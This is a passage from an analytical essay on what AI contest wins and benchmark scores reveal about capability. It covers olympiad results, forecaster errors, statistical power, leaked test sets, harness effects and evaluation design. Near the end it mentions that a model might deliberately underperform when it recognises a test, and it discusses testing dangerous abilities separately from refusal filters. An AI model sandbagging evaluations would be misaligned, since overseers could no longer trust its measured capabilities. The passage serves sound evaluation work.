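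The weakness in this reply is that outsiders had only OpenAI's word that its methods were general. Google DeepMind said it had given its model a collection of worked solutions and some hints on approaching olympiad problems. Burnham also mentions a professor who claimed to have got gold-level results from Gemini 2.5 Pro with supporting software and no further training, though nobody had independently verified this when Burnham wrote. If true, it would suggest that the companies' experimental models had gained little new ability. It would also support the broader claim that general-purpose models could do olympiad mathematics, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on the market.

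Another reply is that hardly anyone expected the result. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of AI reaching olympiad gold by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. People who still held those views in July 2025 should have changed them a good deal. Burnham accepted this for anyone who didn't know what AI could already do. He had followed the models' progress all year, so he had learned most of what the medal showed months before it was won.

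### Weak evidence and missing ability

If a system is equally likely to win with or without an ability (a likelihood ratio of 1), the win should not change an estimate of whether it has that ability. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the system could solve problems creatively should still think so after such a win. Concluding that the system can't do it would require evidence that the ability is missing.

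The models' failure on problem 6 was also weak evidence about this ability. Suppose a system with the ability would solve a problem this hard 10% of the time, and one without it 1% of the time. Failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.99, or 0.91, and lowers the estimate from 20% to 18.5%. Burnham likewise wrote that the failure ruled out only extremely rapid progress, and that the new models might have abilities this set of problems couldn't reveal.

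Newer models achieved a perfect olympiad score and major research results within about 14 months, so these later successes don't show that the 2025 medal was strong evidence after all. But anyone who had treated Burnham's argument as a reason to expect slow progress would have been badly wrong.

### The record of slow forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. Researchers did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and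 OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026.

Forecasts like these can serve as likelihoods. In 2022, the experts gave olympiad gold a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally should therefore have given the experts' view of AI a 79% probability after the medal. That is a single event, but the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern on three language-model benchmarks. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology.

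Discounting contest results caused some of these errors. Todd admits expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". Sceptics applied the same discount to the olympiad, and in mathematics it was too large.

But it can't explain most of the record, because many of the forecasts were about test scores. Someone who thinks a benchmark means little for real work has no reason to predict low scores on it. Todd expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. Todd attributes the low forecast to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and to a failure to see that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

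A survey of people who mostly expected rapid progress separates the two kinds of error better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast among 421 people was a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Their underestimate of demand fits the idea that people discount test results too heavily, although revenue also depends on prices and marketing, and the survey had given them an outdated baseline.

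Todd notes that most of the cautious forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by October 2026, and they were right. How much to discount a test result therefore depends on what one is using it to predict. In mathematics, a forecaster could have agreed with Burnham about the medal and still predicted rapid progress from the trend in scores.

### What raises or lowers the likelihood ratio

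New problems raise the ratio because a system can't win by reproducing memorised answers. But a problem that is new to the contestants may be familiar to a model trained on most of the mathematical literature. One problem in the 2025 American olympiad was related to Gabriel graphs, a topic Burnham thinks the organisers didn't expect any contestant to recognise. Several language models identified the topic but couldn't solve the problem.

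A wide margin, like AlphaFold's at CASP, helps to rule out luck, but a narrow one may provide no evidence that the winner is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart 93.5% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, no true difference in skill would make this result more than 1.003 times as probable as it would be if the teams were equally good. Even at a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, that ratio is at most 6.8.

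The earlier seasons of that contest are more informative than the latest win. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026, which is good evidence that the bots have improved a great deal. The summer result doesn't establish which team is now better.

A contest's breadth matters because a specialist system can win a narrow one. AlphaGeometry 2, the companion system that solved the only geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad, writes its proofs in a language made for Euclidean geometry, so its success is almost no evidence of skill at anything else. A contest that mixes several kinds of problem is harder for a specialist to win, but even the full olympiad covers a limited range. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt observes that contest problems call for "a very constrained set of techniques", whereas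 a researcher may try anything. A system that has mastered those techniques could win gold and still be poor at research, so a gold medal is weaker evidence of research ability than of skill at next year's olympiad.

Specialised preparation also weakens a win as evidence of wider ability, because it makes a win more likely even without that ability. A win without such preparation is better evidence, if outsiders can confirm that there was none. When they can't, reading the solutions can help. For example, AlphaProof's case-by-case proof showed more about its creativity than its score did.

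### Several wins with the same explanation

If two wins were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. Two wins in the harder kind of contest would have a combined ratio of 16 × 16 = 256, which would raise an estimate of 20% to 98%. Wins are independent in this sense if, among systems without the ability, those that won one contest are no more likely than the rest to win the other. This is seldom true of similar contests. Whatever let a system win one olympiad without the wider ability, such as heavy training on past papers, will probably help it win the next.

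Suppose a system without the ability has a 5% chance of winning a first contest but, if it wins, a 60% chance of winning a similar one. A system with the ability has an 80% chance each time. The likelihood ratio for the second win is then only 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3, so that win raises the estimate from 80% to 84%. If a system without the ability still had only a 5% chance in the second contest, the estimate would rise to 98%.

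Repeated wins in similar contests still make luck a less likely explanation, because a system that won once by chance will probably not win again. They do little to rule out the possibility that the system's skill is narrow. A win in a very different contest, where practice on olympiad problems would not help, would be better evidence of wider ability.

Wins by different companies can overlap just as much. In 2025 Epoch AI pooled the results of many models on 290 FrontierMath problems. At least one model had solved 165 of them, and 140 of those were solved in at least two of the six groups of test runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concludes that if one model can solve a problem, another probably can too. A second company's success on the same problems therefore adds less evidence about AI in general than success on new ones would.

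By 2026 the olympiad no longer separated the leading systems. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched RedNote's perfect score of 42. But Huawei announced a perfect score at about the same time, and the investor Deedy Das said that four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, also scored 42 when he gave them the problems. A perfect score from a seventh model would show that its developer had caught up, but it would be almost no evidence that the model was better than the other six.

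## Designing capability evaluations

Organisers can prevent many of the failures that make wins misleading, but each remedy takes money or time, or makes the competition less open. Which remedies are worthwhile depends on the decision someone will base on the score.

### Enough questions to tell two systems apart

Suppose two systems answer the same n questions and disagree on a share q of them, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. Only those questions help to show which system is better, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about √(q/n). Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% significance level. For that, d has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

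n = 2.8² × q / d².

If the systems disagree on 10% of questions and one is truly better by 1 point, the test needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 7,800 questions. Other cases work the same way:

| Questions on which the systems disagree | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

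Giving both systems the same questions greatly reduces the number needed to compare them. If two systems scoring near 90% answered separate sets, each set would need about 14,100 questions for the evaluation to detect a 1-point difference.

The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, has 120 tasks, so each task is worth 0.8 points. If two models got different results on 12 tasks, one would have to solve at least ten of those 12, a lead of 6.7 points, for the difference to be statistically significant. ARC Prize's *Results* shows the top six entries in November 2026 between 93.3% and 95.8%, a range of three tasks, which is too small for the test to rank them.

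More questions would help a test separate systems with close scores, but they can be very expensive. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,300. At that price per game, 7,800 games would cost about $2.5 million per model. It costs almost nothing to publish intervals and give shared ranks to systems that the test can't separate, as Arena partly does with its rank spreads. There may then be no single winner. A contest that has to award one prize can still break a tie by raw score, as long as nobody treats the tie-break as a measurement.

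Repeated runs help with a different source of noise, since the same model can succeed on a task once and fail the next time. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, using the Standard harness, scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with no reasoning. One run at each setting can't show whether a little reasoning lowers the model's score or the difference is noise.

For ranking models across many kinds of work, adding benchmarks can help more than adding tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the ranking's reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Planning the tests this way could cut costs by up to 83%. The estimate ignores the cost of setting up each extra benchmark and assumes that the new benchmarks are about as informative as the old ones.

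### Hidden and fresh test sets

ARC Prize keeps its private tasks offline but has to send the semi-private ones to developers' servers, and it accepts that these may gradually leak. It requires developers to agree to keep none of the data, and it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Models are more likely to have trained on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores catch up, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. This check no longer works once models approach 100% on both sets, because the gap then closes even without a leak.

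ARC Prize makes a related check before it verifies an outside team's system. On ARC-AGI-3, the public and semi-private scores must be within 15 points of each other, and ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher because the public games are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize tested itself, scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%). That gap would pass the check, although it could result from training on the public games, or from chance, since there are so few games.

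Developers can train a model for a test's format even when the questions are secret. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3 but was statistically tied with two other models on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. This only suggests that familiarity with the format helped, because the two tests may require different skills. An organiser can guard against such training by keeping the format secret too, as Epoch AI does with a set of puzzles from a game it has not named.

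Questions written after a model's training ended protect against memorised answers even if a developer breaks its promises. CASP and the Konwinski Prize both used them. The organiser then has to show that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, and this was difficult even when the test used photographs. People also have to check each question. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues had between two and ten members of the public attempt each task and kept only those that at least two people solved.

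Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find bad ones. Epoch AI shows readers the models' working for only ten public FrontierMath questions, and it blocks bots from its logs to keep the text out of training data. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark's tasks were open to inspection. Organisers could get some of the same benefit by publishing each hidden test set when they retire it, though corrections would come too late for anyone who had already relied on the scores.

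### ARC Prize and Claude Fable 5

A rule that developers may not keep test data is useful only if the organiser is willing to forgo a result to enforce it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a policy of keeping all users' prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that policy. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

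The risk from one test may have been small, since keeping prompts for 30 days doesn't mean training on them. But outsiders can rarely detect a leak afterwards, and an exception would have cast doubt on later Claude scores and been unfair to companies that had accepted the rule. Without one, buyers had no verified ARC score when a leading model went on sale.

ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. By November it had listed scores of 98.5% on the first version of ARC and 89.2% on the second, but still had none for ARC-AGI-3. An organiser that expects more such cases could prepare a small set of tasks to use once and then retire, which would give a rougher score without the delay.

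### Less detail in the feedback

Organisers usually protect a hidden set by limiting how often teams can submit, but they can also limit how much each result reveals. Suppose a hidden set has 120 pass-or-fail tasks. A list of the tasks an entry passed could take 2¹²⁰ forms. A total score has 121 possible values, a score rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points has 21, and a notice of whether the entry beat the previous best has two.

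Honest teams lose little from rounding. For a system that scores about 90%, the standard error on 120 tasks is 2.7 points, so most of the detail that rounding removes is noise. The Ladder uses the same principle when it withholds a new score until a team has clearly improved.

Attacks by Allouah and Duchi showed that leaderboards reporting many separate task scores need further protection. Their remedy, the Frontier Ladder, updates the published results only when an entry clearly improves the best score for some weighting of the tasks, and it adds random noise to its decisions. This works well for a few tasks, but the test data it needs grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so an organiser with a dozen task scores may do better to combine some of them.

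In the 2025 ARC contest, Chollet and colleagues based the live leaderboard on the semi-private tasks and scored entries on the private ones only once, after the contest closed. They also changed how Kaggle reported scores, to reduce overfitting. Developers understandably dislike sparse feedback, because a single rounded number doesn't help them find a fault. Public tasks with complete logs can help them do that without leading them to overfit to the hidden set.

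### Two harnesses and a price

An organiser who wants both to compare models and to inform customers can report two scores, one with a standard harness and one with the developer's own, as ARC Prize now does for ARC-AGI-3. This requires paying for two sets of runs, and it helps only if people who quote a score also say which harness was used.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. ARC Prize's summary table still lists scores from both harnesses in one column.

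Even a standard harness changes over time. After ARC Prize reworded the instructions it gives models on ARC-AGI-3, it did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. It also tested Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort on that benchmark because time was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Each score therefore needs the harness version and settings listed next to it, or a later reader may mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

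Organisers should report cost because more computing often raises a system's score. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, using the prices that any customer would pay. ARC Prize's policy also limits each run to $10,000, but GPT-6 Astra's runs cost between $17,300 and $49,800. A spending limit makes sense for comparing products, but if a system is still improving when it reaches the limit, its score may be well below what it can achieve.

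A model's safeguards are also part of the test conditions. Fable 5 had filters that blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Depending on the settings, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer those questions instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the older model answering the blocked questions, the score was 93.2% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the score was 55.6% and ranked 94th. Which score is relevant to a biologist, for example, depends on whether they have switched on the older model. Neither shows what Fable 5 would score without its filters.

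### Stating in advance what a score should predict

A test can be large, secret and fair and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers distinguish construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is named after) from predictive validity (how well its scores predict an outcome outside the test). An organiser can address both by deciding what the score will be used for before writing any questions.

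Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) takes this approach. One of its questions is whether AI can do a whole job rather than parts of it, which tests made of isolated bug fixes or mathematics problems can't answer. The Remote Labor Index comes closer because it uses real projects from freelancing websites and has people compare the AI's work with a human professional's. Epoch AI's favourite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

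Realism makes it harder to get a large sample. A test in which an agent runs one café has a sample size of one, and the café's profits also depend on its location. Epoch AI expects such tests to be repeated case studies. These can reveal that an agent fails to order milk, but they can't detect a small difference between two agents.

Suppose a software company wants to use a benchmark to choose coding agents. Before it sees any results, it predicts in writing that maintainers will accept more fixes from agents with higher scores over the next three months, and it sets the lowest correlation that would justify using the benchmark. It then gives ten agents comparable work and counts the accepted fixes. If the company chose the outcome afterwards, it could look at accepted fixes, hours saved and customer complaints, and report whichever agreed with the benchmark. Even with the outcome chosen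 in advance, a correlation across only ten agents would have to exceed about 0.63 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

The check should also show that the benchmark adds to what the company already knows. Gevers and Daelemans did this in their study of commonsense tests. They fitted a formula to the results of five families of language models and used it to predict a sixth family's results on other tasks. They compared these predictions with ones that used only model size and scores on tests unrelated to common sense. The commonsense scores improved the predictions most consistently for a task about false beliefs and one about whether short stories are physically plausible. They were of little use for sarcasm. A developer could therefore use the tests for some purposes, but not for as many as the name "commonsense" suggests. The tasks being predicted were also multiple-choice,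 so the study doesn't show how well the benchmarks predict results at work.

Some measures need less interpretation because their units have a practical meaning. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post, recommends measures such as the length of task a model can complete, or how much AI speeds up people's work. These are harder to obtain than a percentage of correct answers. A speed-up measured in one group of programmers may also not apply to another, so predictions based on these measures still need to be checked.

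### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A system that succeeds under fair conditions, without leaked answers or hidden help, can do the task. A failure may mean that the system lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. The harness partly caused GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI said it had previously traced another surprisingly low score to a harness. A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognises a test.

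Bayes' rule shows how the testers' effort matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network. A model without the ability would pass the test 1% of the time by luck. A model with it would pass 50% of the time in a careless test and 90% of the time in a careful one:

| Test | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
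|---|---|---|
| Careless | 93% | 11% |
| Careful | 96% | 2.5% |

An evaluation for dangerous abilities should aim for the best score anyone could get from the model, using good tools, expert prompting, plenty of computing and many attempts. This extra effort hardly changes what a success means, but it makes a failure much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts at an attack has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker may need only one success, so the 30% average would greatly understate the danger.

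Safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a test of dangerous knowledge through the public version would mostly have measured the filter. Testers need a version without the filter to find out what the model can do, and a separate test of how easily someone could get past the filter.

Two of Epoch AI's questions suggest that even a careful test can miss an ability. One is whether models can improve through repeated attempts after release. If they can, a test before release can't establish an upper limit on their abilities. Epoch AI checks for this by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and as of August 2026 it had seen little or no improvement. The other question is how far a model can get by thinking longer. Experiments tend to show slow gains, but an ability that is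 too expensive today may become affordable as prices fall. Testers can allow for this by spending more than an attacker could now afford and reporting how the score rises with spending.

Reliability needs a separate test, because a hospital or bank wants to know what usually happens and how bad the failures are under the settings its own staff will use. The best of ten attempts doesn't show what staff can expect if they make only one. If errors are independent, an agent that completes each step correctly 90% of the time will finish a ten-step job without an error only 35% of the time. Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a system makes no serious error in 300 independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is still about 1%. Organisers can look for the worst cases more efficiently by choosing difficult inputs, but the failure rate on those inputs doesn't estimate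 the rate in normal use.

### The cost of better tests

Many of these remedies are slow and expensive, and AI may master a test soon after it appears. The host of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* raised this objection with Greg Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski, saying that new benchmarks can cost millions of dollars and last only months. Epoch AI concedes part of this objection in *RIP classic benchmarks*. The old recipe for a benchmark was a set of short, text-only questions that are easy to mark and that human experts answer better than AI. Epoch AI calls this recipe obsolete and says the alternatives take more time and money.

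Adamczewski replied that the information also becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. Burnham suggested comparing the cost of benchmarks with AI companies' revenue. Both build benchmarks for a living, but the argument is sound where a wrong decision would be expensive. It is weaker for a company choosing between two models that would serve it equally well, because that company has no reason to pay for 7,800 questions.

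They also described ways to save time. AI tools already help to build tests, and Adamczewski guessed that they doubled the speed of the work. Another approach is to choose a type of task that can be made harder. In Adamczewski's benchmark, MirrorCode, a model has to recreate an existing program from its documentation and by experimenting with a working copy, without seeing the original code. The programs range from a few lines of code to about 100,000, and larger ones exist. Even so, models mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. The approach also needs an exact specification, which most jobs don't have.

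Burnham recommended releasing a small trial version first and abandoning the project if models already do well on it. A trial of 20 tasks is far too small to rank two good models. If one model succeeded where the other failed on half the tasks, the trial could reliably detect only a difference in success rate of about 44 percentage points or more. But a small trial can give early warning of a dangerous ability, because a few fair successes are enough to show that the ability exists. Showing that a model lacks the ability still requires the full test, which is slow and expensive.
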